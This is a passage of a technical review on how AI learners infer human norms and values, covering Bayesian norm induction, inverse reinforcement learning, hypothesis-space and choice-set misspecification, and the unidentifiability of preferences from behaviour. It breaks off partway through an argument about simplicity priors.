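For a complete set of norms N, the learner applies Bayes' rule to the other agents' actions a in state s:

P(N | h, s, a) ∝ P(a | h, s, N) P(N)

To find the likelihood, the learner plans on the others' behalf. It computes what each action would be worth to an agent that obeys N, then assumes Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 1. Repeating this for every possible set of norms is infeasible, so the learner treats the norms as independent and updates each one separately. This shortcut, a mean-field approximation, gives:

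P_new(ν) ∝ P(a | h, s, ν) P_old(ν)

The price is that the learner computes each norm's likelihood as if that norm were the only one in force.

Suppose an agent stands next to an apple on a neighbour's land and can take it, for a reward of 1, or leave it, for 0. Violating a norm subtracts 1 from the reward. If a norm forbids taking the apple, both options therefore yield 0 and the agent leaves it half the time. Without the norm, it leaves the apple only 27% of the time. Each apple left alone therefore multiplies the odds of the norm by about 1.9, and each theft lowers them by about a third. The learner initially gives every norm a 5% probability and obeys a norm once its probability reaches 95%, so it would need to see ten apples left alone and no thefts. An agent that stays off bare ground provides almost no evidence of a norm, because it had no reason to go there.

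### Five norms among sixty-eight

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran their experiments in an environment adapted from Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of multi-agent simulations. Three experienced agents (a cleaner, a farmer and an "egalitarian") followed five norms with complete confidence. The norms included respecting other agents' apples, leaving sparse patches alone, cleaning the river and paying the cleaner. A fourth agent watched them for 300 steps while collecting apples itself. The researchers ran each condition 13 times.

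Recall is the share of the norms in force that the learner accepted, and precision is the share of accepted norms that were in force. The last two columns of the table convert these averages into approximate counts.

| Steps watched | Recall | Precision | True norms accepted | False norms accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
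| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 4.2 | 8.8 |

By the end, the learner had accepted about 13 norms, of which about 9 were false. This is far better than chance, since 13 rules picked at random would include only one of the five true norms. But the learner became less accurate the longer it watched. In the second half of the run, it added about one true norm and five false ones.

The learner's probabilities were also far too high. About two in three of the norms it accepted at a 95% threshold were false. With accurate probabilities, at most one in twenty would have been. The error must lie in how the learner interpreted the evidence, because its prior was too low to explain it. The prior gave each of the 68 candidate norms a 5% probability, for an expected total of 3.4, fewer than the true number.

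### Why the learner accepted false norms

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan inspected the runs and found that the learner sometimes mistook a regularity of the world for a rule. Pollution in the river rarely exceeded 55% because agents kept cleaning it, and the learner concluded that nobody may move when pollution is above that level. They call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". One plausible explanation is that agents who had to stand still whenever the river was too polluted would have a good reason to clean it, so cleaning is evidence for the false prohibition as well as for the real obligation.

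A learner that considered both rules together could infer that the obligation already explains the cleaning. Updating each rule separately prevents this inference, which can make a large difference. Suppose two rules each have a prior of 5%, and the agents' behaviour is 361 times as likely when at least one is in force as when neither is. Updated separately, each rule rises to 95% and the learner accepts both. An exact calculation considering both together gives a 97.5% probability that at least one is in force but only 50% for each, so the learner would accept neither until it had seen a case that distinguished them.

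The candidate list contained many such pairs. Its 68 rules included 21 versions of "clean the river", which combined seven pollution thresholds with three roles, and 17 versions of "leave apples alone where few grow". Some of the resulting errors are harmless. A cleaner who must act at 30% pollution must also act at 35%, so a learner that accepts both rules behaves correctly, although the second lowers its precision. But a false ban on moving beside a dirty river would stop the learner from doing anything useful there. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did not count the errors of each kind, but their averages imply about nine false norms even in runs with only one norm in force, which suggests that many errors did not come from overlap with real norms.

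The learner also missed a real norm. The farmer had to pay the cleaner in apples, but this meant chasing the cleaner across the map, and the farmer often failed. After 300 steps, the learner's average belief in this obligation was only 0.4. It had no way to represent an agent that tries to comply and fails, so it treated each failure as evidence against the obligation. A person watching the farmer run after the cleaner with an apple would probably infer that the obligation existed.

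*Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) later applied the same kind of rule induction to medical data.

 The healthcare study notes that the method can learn norms that serve no function, and adds adaptive learning rates to the belief updates.

### Passing norms on and inventing them

A norm outlasts the agents who follow it only if newcomers learn it in time. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan simulated six agents, two in each role. Three of the six knew the norms at the start. When an agent reached the end of its life, a newcomer that gave every norm a probability of 5% replaced it. The ban on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because a newcomer could learn it from all five other agents. But obligations died out even when agents lived for 600 steps.

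Part of the reason is that a young cleaner could learn a cleaner's duties only from the one other cleaner. The way agents handled uncertainty probably made this worse. Every 10 steps, each agent drew a new set of norms to follow, including each norm with a probability equal to the agent's confidence in it. To fulfil a duty that takes 10 to 20 steps, an agent has to draw it at least twice in a row. An agent that is 70% sure of the duty would start it in 70% of cases but still be following it after the next draw in only 49%. Newcomers would then see the duty fulfilled less often than the older agents' confidence in it would suggest, and would become less confident in it themselves.

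In another experiment, three learners started together with no experienced agents to watch. They tried out norms at random, saw one another complying and became more confident, until all three agreed on a set of norms without anyone being punished. In 8 of the 13 runs they agreed on the useful rule that egalitarians must clean the river. But the ban on moving when pollution exceeds 55% was just as common, and in 6 runs they agreed not to move while facing east.

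The learner was wrong to attribute the ban on moving beside a dirty river to experienced agents, who did not hold it. But once the three novices all acted on the same belief, it became a real norm among them. The designers had given each agent a penalty for violating any norm it believed in, so the agents had a reason to comply whether or not the norm did any good. A learner that infers norms only from compliance can be right about what a community does and still have no evidence that the rule is worth keeping.

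### Learning norms from punishment

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan compare their 300 steps with the millions that model-free agents need. These agents gradually adjust their estimates of how well actions turn out, much as people form habits, rather than planning with a model of the world.

In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) placed 24 such agents in a field of berries of five colours. Berries ripen faster when more of them share a colour, so everyone gains if the agents agree on one, but different agents prefer different colours. Most runs lasted 10 million steps. In one long run, 11 agents preferred red and the other 13 belonged to three smaller groups. Each group first planted its own colour, but two of the smaller groups later switched to red. The agents reached a convention by learning only from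 their own rewards, without being given a list of possible conventions.

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) added learning from punishment. Its agents could zap one another with a beam, and all of them could see a public record of who had zapped whom and in what circumstances. Each agent trained a neural network on this record to predict, from a single image, whether the group would punish the behaviour shown. The agent received a bonus for zapping when its network predicted disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it did not.

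In a similar berry game, groups with this mechanism planted more than half of the field in one colour on average, and earned more than groups without it. Some groups, however, settled on blue, which no agent preferred, because early chance patterns of planting and punishment had reinforced themselves.

The prediction networks also had to stop learning after 50 million steps. When Vinitsky and colleagues let them continue in a second game about cleaning up pollution, cooperation rose and then collapsed. One possible reason is that once a norm succeeds and nobody misbehaves, the networks get no new examples of punishment and may forget what the group disapproves of. Training lasted up to about 450 million steps, which left plenty of time for this forgetting.

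### Where the saving comes from

Fifty million steps is about 170,000 times as many as 300, but this ratio does not measure the benefit of Bayesian inference. The model-free agents had to learn from images how to see, move and harvest, and were creating norms together instead of learning existing ones. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave their learner a symbolic description of every state, a reasonably accurate model of the world and the other agents, a motive to comply, and a list of rules that included all five correct ones.

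The list probably accounts for much of the saving. There are about 10.4 million ways to choose five rules from 68, so 24 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would identify the right set. A learner without the list would first have to discover that territory, pollution and an agent's appearance matter. With the list, even a crude method that counts how often agents break each rule might finish within a few hundred steps.

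Unlike simple counting, Bayesian inference gives more weight to compliance when an agent gives something up, such as a ripe apple, than when it gives up nothing. It also draws evidence about many rules from a single action and needs no punishments. To measure how much the inference contributes, researchers could give a model-free learner the same 68 rules as inputs, or compare the Bayesian method with a simple counting method. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran neither comparison. The drawback of their method is computing time, because the learner has to plan for every other agent under every candidate norm.

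A more recent benchmark, *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), removes some of the differences between the two kinds of study. It places a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or other setting that already has one hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm. The benchmark includes 50 of these norms, such as which door to use or how a queue should bend. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm by watching others and seeing who receives a red cross for a violation. It must then complete new errands without breaking the norm.

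| Learner | Experience with each norm | Errands completed without a violation, familiar layout | The same, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network on symbolic or image input, depending on version | 1 million steps | 8–13% | 2% |
| Best human participant for each norm | 200 steps | 88% | 88% |

The human figure overstates typical performance because it takes the best of about four people for each norm, but the gap between the people and the networks is still very large. One version of the network completed every errand when Li and colleagues removed the penalties for violations and collisions, so an inability to move around does not explain the gap. With the penalties in place, it completed only about a tenth of its goals, so it may have learned to avoid penalties by doing little. Of seven language models given the same 200 steps, the three strongest scored between the networks and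 the people, with the best at 55% on familiar layouts, while the four smaller ones scored 3% or less.

The human participants had no list of 50 norms. They presumably brought their own ideas about doors, queues and seats, which suggests that fast learning depends on having suitable hypotheses but that a designer need not write them all down. Li and colleagues did not test a Bayesian learner with a supplied list, so their results cannot show how well one would do. Norms are also easier to learn in their world than in most communities, because it has one fixed norm and every violation brings an immediate, public sanction.

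### Learning how agents weigh their values

Agents who obey the same norms may still want different things. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate what a value means from how much an agent cares about it. Each value i has its own reward function R_i, which measures how well an action serves that value. Agent j's overall reward is a weighted sum:

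R_j(s, a) = Σ w_i R_i(s, a)

In their example, a driver chooses between a city route, which scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route, which scores −2.1 and −1.2. If she gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so she takes the motorway, even though it is slower and efficiency matters more to her.

The learner first works out what each value means from pairs of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each pair τ and τ′, it receives a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much better τ serves the value:

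y = exp A(τ) / (exp A(τ) + exp A(τ′))

A(τ) is the total reward for that value along τ. The learner needs numbers rather than a simple ranking to work out how large a gain in one value makes up for a loss in another. A neural network then adjusts its rewards until they reproduce these numbers. Once it has learned the values' meanings, the learner uses IRL to find the weights that best reproduce an agent's behaviour.

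Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulated worlds. In the first, which has 1,200 states, a firefighter in a burning high-rise balances professionalism against proximity, defined here as saving as many lives as possible at any risk. In the second, drivers who care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency cross a network of 714 road segments based on Shanghai. The researchers checked whether the learned agent visited the same states and took the same actions as the original, and whether the learned rewards ranked 1,000 random pairs of trajectories correctly.

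For the firefighters, the learner recovered the weights to within about 0.002 and ranked more than 99% of pairs correctly. For the drivers, it reproduced their behaviour exactly but often got the weights wrong. The table lists weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

| Driver's true weights | Learned weights | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 99.8% |
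| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |

The errors arise because sustainability and efficiency are correlated. Driving on fast roads in this network also tends to use less fuel, so a driver who cares about time and one who cares about fuel often choose the same route. More observations of drivers on this map would not identify the weights, because Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues computed how often each driver would take each road directly from the driver's true policy, which is equivalent to watching an unlimited number of trips.

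The mistake would matter if the map changed. Suppose a new road saves 1 unit of time but burns 4 extra units of fuel, with no difference in comfort. The driver in the last row, who doesn't care about fuel, would take it for a gain of 0.67. Under the learned weights, the time saved is worth 0.45 and the extra fuel loses about 0.59, so the learner would predict that the driver would refuse. Observing choices between saving time and saving fuel would reveal the error, but a learner that only watches has to wait for such choices to arise.

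The designers supplied the names of the values, the features of each state, a model of how the world works and the assumption that agents add up their values with fixed weights. They also calculated the comparisons from the true rewards, whereas human ratings would be noisy. In the road world, the three input features (fuel use, comfort cost and travel time) were the same quantities that defined the three values, so the network only had to match each value to one input. In the firefighter world, the network had to learn more complicated rules, and its estimates of the individual rewards were less exact.

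The method also assumes that everyone in a society means the same thing by each value. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to societies by grouping agents with similar value systems, again in synthetic worlds.

An earlier study, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), applied IRL to demonstrations from real people. Participants identified as Latino or White and played a game based on the cooking game Overcooked, in which they could act altruistically. The learned rewards differed between the groups in line with their behaviour. But nobody knows the participants' true weights, so researchers can check the learned rewards only against behaviour. The Shanghai drivers show that a learner can match behaviour perfectly with the wrong weights.

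## When the true value is missing from the hypothesis space

The learner that got the Shanghai drivers' weights wrong could represent the right ones, and a few well-chosen trips would have corrected it. A learner whose hypothesis space lacks the true value cannot learn it from any amount of evidence. Applying Bayes' rule still leads it to an answer, often with great confidence, as when the newcomer overlooked the wasps' nest in the orchard.

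### The least bad candidate

Suppose a learner considers two hypotheses, A and B, and starts with equal confidence in both. It then observes 50 choices. Each observed choice has a probability of 0.6 under A, 0.5 under B and 0.9 under the true hypothesis, which is not on the learner's list. The odds of A over B are then:

(0.6 / 0.5)⁵⁰ ≈ 9,100

The learner is now 99.99% sure of A, which is false. If the list had included the true hypothesis, the same choices would have favoured it over A by (0.9 / 0.6)⁵⁰, or about 640 million to 1. Watching for longer strengthens the error, and after 100 such choices the odds favour A over B by 83 million to 1.

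This happens because Bayes' rule divides by the total for all the listed hypotheses, so only the ratios between them matter. Probabilities of 0.06 and 0.05 would have given the same posterior as 0.6 and 0.5. The division removes the absolute numbers, which would have shown that A fits the data poorly. If each choice was between two options, A predicts about 20 exceptions in 50 choices, and the learner saw none.

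In general, and under some technical conditions, the posterior settles on the candidate with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth:

D(h) = Σ p(d) log [ p(d) / P(d | h) ]

Here p(d) is the true probability of observation d, and the sum is over all possible observations. The divergence is 0 for a hypothesis that matches the true probabilities and large for one that gives low probabilities to things that often happen. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) attributes the result to Berk (1966). *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) warns that the winning hypothesis may not be meaningful.

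According to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), such a posterior remains valid for anyone who accepts this measure of fit. A value learner has reason not to accept it, because the hypothesis that best predicts what people do may be far from what they care about. For example, if villagers avoid an orchard because of a wasp nest, a rule against entering the orchard predicts where they walk just as well as the wasps do. But a visitor who decides that the rule binds only villagers will walk into the nest.

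A missing hypothesis does less harm if the hypothesis space contains a close substitute. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a learned reward can work about as well in new environments as the expert's behaviour. The result holds if some reward in the learner's space is close to the true one and would produce the expert's behaviour in every environment. The orchard rule fails this condition because the villagers would walk through the orchard if somebody removed the nest.

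A learner can also hedge. *A unified decision model* describes a decision-maker who prepares for the worst case within a divergence of ε from each candidate. If ε is large enough, this keeps the decision-maker from underestimating a risk in the long run. In the example with two options per choice, the truth is at a divergence of 0.23 from A. A learner that doesn't know the truth can't compute that number, so somebody has to guess ε.

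### Why a toy world hides the fault

The designer of a toy world chooses both the true value and the list of candidates, and naturally includes the true value in the list. In the world of apples and rivers, the 68 candidate norms included all five that the agents followed. A learner can do well on such a test even if it would handle an unlisted value badly. Theorists also often assume that the true value is among the candidates. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) drops the requirement that the learner can copy the expert's policy, but still assumes that the true reward belongs to the learner's class of rewards.

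Deleting the true value from the list would expose the fault, and robotics researchers have run a version of that test with real people.

### People who look irrational under every hypothesis

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that infers both what a person wants and β, the reliability of the person's choices. Most learners fix β in advance. When the robot estimates β instead, a person who cares about something outside the hypothesis space will look erratic under every hypothesis, and the estimate will fall. At β = 0 all hypotheses make the same predictions, so the evidence leaves the prior unchanged and the robot in effect ignores behavior it cannot explain.

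Bobu and colleagues used a jointed robot arm that carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. Its model used three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. They combined 19 sets of feature weights with nine values of β, which gave 171 hypotheses with equal priors. Twelve people then guided the arm by hand.

| What people tried to show | Did the robot have this feature? | What the robot inferred |
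|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with a high β, from 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from the person's body | No | No clear favourite, and the lowest values of β |
| The same, from another starting position | No | From some demonstrations, a confident belief that the person cared about the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Little from one demonstration, the right weights from all twelve |

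The third row is the dangerous case because β stayed high even though the candidate was wrong. From the new starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the wrong candidate explained them well. In the last row, the robot measured closeness to the table along the whole route, so the ideal path lowered the cup at once. People lowered it gradually, which looked like error. A low β can mean that a feature is missing or that the robot has the wrong model of how people choose, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish these causes.

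Twelve people also corrected the arm by pushing it while it moved. When the correction concerned a feature the robot lacked, a robot with a fixed β changed parts of its behaviour that had been right, and ended up further from what the person wanted than a robot that estimated β. When the robot had the feature, the two performed about equally well.

A robot that ignores a correction avoids learning the wrong lesson, but it still has to learn the right one. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) summarises a later method in which people teach the robot a new feature by moving its arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, for example from above the laptop outwards. *Environment Edits* extends this to moving the objects. Because the robot's path stays the same, only the object that moved can explain the person's intervention. Both methods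 require a person who has noticed what is missing.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which the robot's feature list includes the relevant feature but the demonstrations don't show how much the person cares about it. Someone who carries a cup past a laptop at varying distances may not care about the distance, or may be busy keeping the cup upright. The model gives each feature i its own reliability β_i and weight θ_i. The likelihood depends only on their product, so when β_i is near 0, every value of θ_i fits about equally well. The robot looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations, says which ones it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations.

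In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, the learned behaviour improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the robot named the neglected feature, but worsened by 0.018 when it asked for more demonstrations without guidance. Both changes are small, and the researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to set the robot's prior and direct its questions about which of two movements a person prefers.

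The search in *Robots That Know What to Ask* considers every set of neglected features. Four features give 16 sets, eight give 256, and thirty give more than a billion. With eight features, Merker and colleagues first had a language model discard the irrelevant ones. The robot can ask about a laptop only if someone has already given it a feature for laptops.

### Options the person never had

A hypothesis about someone's values predicts their behaviour only when combined with an assumption about which options they have. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when that assumption is wrong. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because she hasn't noticed a cheaper packet that contains more. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

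The error can reverse the observer's conclusion. Suppose a walker has two routes, which cross 8 and 9 squares of lava, and takes the first. The observer considers two hypotheses: each square of lava lowers the walker's utility by 0.5, or raises it by 0.5. With β = 1, her choice favours disliking lava by about 1.6 to 1. Now suppose the observer wrongly believes that she had three routes, which crossed 8, 4 and 2 squares. Her route then looks like the worst option for someone who dislikes lava, so her choice favours liking lava by 24 to 1.

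Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four 20-by-20 grid worlds. They drew random pairs of lists, one with the routes the simulated person could choose from and one with the routes the robot believed she had. Regret is the reward the robot lost by using the wrong list when it inferred her values. Negative regret means the wrong list happened to help.

| Robot's list compared with the real options | Did the person have the best route? | Average regret |
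|---|---|---|
| Leaves some out | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds some | Yes | −0.04 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds some | No, only the robot's list had it | 0.228 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | No, only the robot's list had it | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The average in the last row is high because of a few cases with large regret, the worst at 24.7. Freedman and colleagues proved why the first two rows mirror each other. If the person would choose the same route from either list, swapping the lists turns each loss into an equal gain, so the average over both orders is exactly 0.

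They suggest giving robots long lists of the options a person might have had, since adding options did less damage than leaving some out and adding others. That advice would not help with the peanuts. The shopper saw only one packet, and a robot with a longer list would just have more evidence that she had turned down something better. The robot can detect its mistake if she does something that isn't on its list, but buying the flashy packet is on both lists.

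In all these experiments, the robot's prior included the true reward, but not in combination with the true options. A learner can therefore fail this way even if its designer has listed every value correctly.

### People who plan with a simpler picture of the world

The shopper overlooked an option, and people overlook things systematically. They plan with simplified versions of the world, which psychologists call construals, because attending to everything would take too much effort. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, describe someone standing in a bicycle lane. An observer who assumes she knows what the lane is for would have to conclude she wants a cyclist to hit her.

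Their remedy is to infer the reward R and the construal T̃ together from the observed behaviour ζ:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much performance a learner can lose by assuming that people know the true world. The limit grows with the size of the rewards, the difference between the true world and the construal, and γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This last term is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so the potential loss is far greater when the distant future matters. Because this is a worst-case limit, it can't be used to estimate the typical loss.

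Rane and colleagues tested for this error using three mazes, each with a pink goal, a yellow goal and square blocks. Some blocks had a notch that simulated walkers could pass through, but not every walker noticed the notches. In two of the mazes, those who didn't could not reach the pink goal. One such walker preferred pink and reached it in one maze, but settled for yellow in the other two. Standard IRL inferred with confidence that she preferred yellow, while the joint model inferred that she preferred pink.

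When 100 people judged the same walks, 70% got this case right, and 98% or 99% got each of the other three. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint model and 0.76 with standard IRL, but both figures rest on only four cases. The joint model needed to consider just two construals, one with notches and one without, both written by its designers. The designers say this would be inadequate in real settings, which have countless features a person might overlook.

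In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) have since applied the approach to a larger environment. They simulated drivers who attend to some objects and ignore others, and inferred each driver's habits of attention from how they drove. In a small grid, they gave standard IRL the true reward and let it add bonuses for driving on ice and adjust the driver's randomness and foresight. It still could not reproduce a driver who tended to overlook ice. The driver it inferred was more erratic, sometimes failed to reach the goal and mostly avoided a patch of ice that the original driver often crossed.

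Banerjee and colleagues then used ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the driverless-car company. Their method recovered the strength of three attentional habits for 215 simulated drivers, using 80 drives per driver, equivalent to 12 minutes on the road. This is good evidence that the inference can work with continuous movement and realistic traffic. But the researchers supplied the reward and the three habits, and generated the driving with the same model they used to interpret it. They also allowed each driver to attend to only one other vehicle. That gives 15 construals in a scene with 15 vehicles, whereas allowing any combination of vehicles would give 32,768.

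In the companion essay *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that people and machines must share concepts before they can share values. The mazes support a weaker version of this claim, that a machine must be able to represent how the walker sees the world, even if it does not see the world that way itself.

### Generating rules from a grammar

Designers can supply parts and a way to combine them instead of writing every hypothesis by hand. For example, a grammar might generate rules of the form "people in [role] must (or must not) do [action] when [condition]". With 4 roles, 5 actions and 10 conditions, it generates 400 rules. Allowing up to three conditions joined by "and" gives 7,000, and raising the number of available conditions to 50 gives 835,000.

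If a learner checks every rule by planning, its computing time grows in proportion to the number of rules. The number of observations it needs can grow much more slowly. In the world of apples and rivers, each apple left alone multiplied the odds of a norm by about 1.9. At that rate, a rule with a prior of 1 in 400 reaches even odds after 10 apples and a rule with a prior of 1 in 835,000 after 22, so a space 2,000 times as large needs only about twice as many observations.

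That calculation assumes that every observation is evidence against every rival rule, but in a large grammar many rules make the same predictions about everything the learner sees. Someone who watches only in the morning cannot tell "Do not take apples" from "Do not take apples before noon". A prior that favours shorter rules will favour the first, but only observations made after noon can test that choice. A larger space also makes it harder to notice that the true value is missing. Bobu and colleagues point out that in a rich enough space, some wrong hypothesis will explain almost any single action, so a learner needs many varied observations to discover that none of the hypotheses fits.

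Recent robotics research has moved from listing hypotheses to generating them. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) represents a demonstrator's intention as a computer program, which can express subgoals, the order of steps and limits on position. It tests each program by checking whether a planner that followed it would act as the demonstrator did. The programs are open-ended, but they rely on a description of the scene that is already divided into objects. A grammar of moral rules would likewise need someone to supply its basic terms. If "wasps" is not one of the conditions, and no combination of the others is equivalent to it, the 835,000 rules do not include the true explanation.

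### Proposing goals from what someone has done

People seem to infer someone's goal by considering a few likely ones rather than every possible goal. When a friend gets up and walks to the kitchen, they think of a snack or a cup of tea, then rule one out based on what the friend does next. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) models this as quick guessing followed by inverse planning.

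One study used the task of spelling a word with lettered blocks, but without a short list of words, so the answer could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks allowed. That gave between 145 and 807 possible words, depending on the scene. The study's model extends Sequential Inverse Plan Search with a step that proposes goals. After each move, it proposes words that would complete the letters already stacked, using statistics about which letters tend to occur together. It then weights each word by how well a plan for spelling it matches the moves so far, corrects for how likely the word was to be proposed, and keeps a small sample of words.

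For example, when someone puts "i" on top of "nk", the model may propose "pink". If the person then puts "t" on top of the "p", a method that only completes words would still rate "pink" as likely. Inverse planning rules it out, because someone spelling "pink" would need the "p" next and wouldn't cover it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their model's guesses with those of 100 people, measuring overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored between 0.33 and 0.36, versus 0.31 for exact inference over every word and 0.30 to 0.32 for guessing without inverse planning. People's guesses overlapped with one another's at 0.44. These differences are modest, but the model resembled people most when it kept only two samples. Both the model and people could also make the mistake of holding on to a word that the first moves had suggested.

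Exact inference takes time in proportion to the number of possible goals, the amount of planning simulated for each and the number of moves. With sampling, the time depends on the number of guesses instead of the number of possible goals, so a larger dictionary adds little time. But the time saved depends on good guesses. A goal that is never guessed gets no support from the evidence, even if it is in the dictionary, and an unusual goal will take longer to come up if the guesses follow common patterns.

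The researchers supplied the dictionary, the word frequencies, the letter statistics and a planner that knew how blocks move. Words suit the method unusually well because dictionaries exist and half a word is a strong clue to the rest. There is no such dictionary for values, and a partly completed act of kindness may be consistent with many different goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using language models to extract statistics about which subgoals go together.

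### Working out what everyone would agree to

So far, the learner has looked for a rule that already exists. People also make new rules and set old ones aside. If a villager cuts through the orchard to fetch a doctor, her neighbours will probably not object, although nobody stated an exception for doctors. Levine, Chater and colleagues explain such judgments in *Resource-rational contractualism* by supposing that people estimate what everyone affected would agree to. Bargaining over every case would take too long, so people imagine the negotiation instead, or settle on a standard they can reuse, such as a rule or a fixed weight on each person's welfare.

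The theory often uses the Nash bargaining solution as the ideal agreement. This solution maximises the product of everyone's gains compared with having no agreement. Suppose two people must divide 10 tokens, worth $1 each to the first person and $2 each to the second. Giving all the tokens to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person would gain nothing and have no reason to agree. Giving each person five tokens produces gains of $5 and $10, whose product of 50 is the highest possible. Levine and colleagues cite experiments in which people who divided resources came close to this solution and considered it fair.

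The bargaining solution also gives less to people who would suffer most if talks broke down, because they have the least bargaining power. Levine and colleagues note that many people think those with little or no bargaining power are still owed basic rights, and they do not present their theory as a complete account of morality. A learner that derived every rule from bargaining would therefore leave out some values that people hold.

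Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems use the same shortcuts. A system would choose the method m that maximises this quantity:

E[ Π Δu_i(x_m) − C(m, x_m) ]

Here x_m is the arrangement that method m produces, Δu_i is person i's gain from it, Π multiplies the gains together, and C is the cost of using the method. In the token example, suppose a stored rule is to make the two people's amounts of money as equal as possible. The first person gets 7 tokens and the second gets 3, so their gains are $7 and $6, and the product is 42. Simulating the negotiation would raise the product to 50, so it is worth doing only if its cost exceeds the rule's by less than 8.

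That answer changes with the choice of units. If the second person's gains are measured in half-dollars, both products double and the simulation is worth up to 16. The same division of tokens is still best, which is an attraction of the Nash solution, but the decision about when to stop following the rule now depends on an arbitrary scale. Someone would have to fix that scale before a machine could use the formula.

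A machine that could do all this would not need a list containing every rule, since it could derive a missing one from people's interests, but it would need to know those interests. With 20 villagers and 10 yes-or-no questions about how to share the orchard, there are 1,024 possible agreements and 20,480 individual gains to estimate, along with what would happen if nobody agreed. Simplifying assumptions can reduce that number, but they bring back the original problem, because the villagers' true interests may be missing from the simplified model. For example, if the model leaves out their fear of wasps, the machine will predict that they would all agree to a path through the orchard.

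## When the assumed model of human choice is wrong

A learner whose hypotheses include the true value can still fail to infer it, because it must also assume something about how people turn values into actions. The woman who walks around the orchard every day may dislike crossing it and plan well. She may love crossing it but plan so badly that she always takes the route she likes least, or she may have no preference and go around out of habit.

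| Explanation | Reward per step | Reward for entering the orchard | Through (4 steps) | Around (7 steps) | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good planner | −1 | −10 | −14 | −7 | Takes the better route |
| Perverse planner | +1 | +10 | +14 | +7 | Takes the worse route |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Goes around whatever the rewards |

She goes around the orchard in all three cases, but a helpful assistant would keep her out of it in the first, lead her into it in the second and leave her alone in the third.

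Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call whatever turns a reward function into behaviour a planner. A person with planner p and reward function R follows the policy π = p(R), and the learner has to infer both p and R from π. They prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces π.

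More observation cannot help, because the proof already assumes that the learner knows what the person would do in every possible situation. The neighbours' routes could settle whether the woman's five detours came from a rule or a preference, but no route that anyone takes can rule out the perverse planner. Without further assumptions, whatever an assistant does, its regret will be at least half of the worst possible under some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour.

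In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of a policy depends on a prior over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The sum runs over all planners. Assuming Boltzmann-rational choice with a fixed β is equivalent to using a prior that puts all its weight on one planner, which is why earlier learners got definite answers.

### Does simplicity settle it?

Perverse planners seem far-fetched, and scientists usually reject far-fetched explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Their argument runs as follows:

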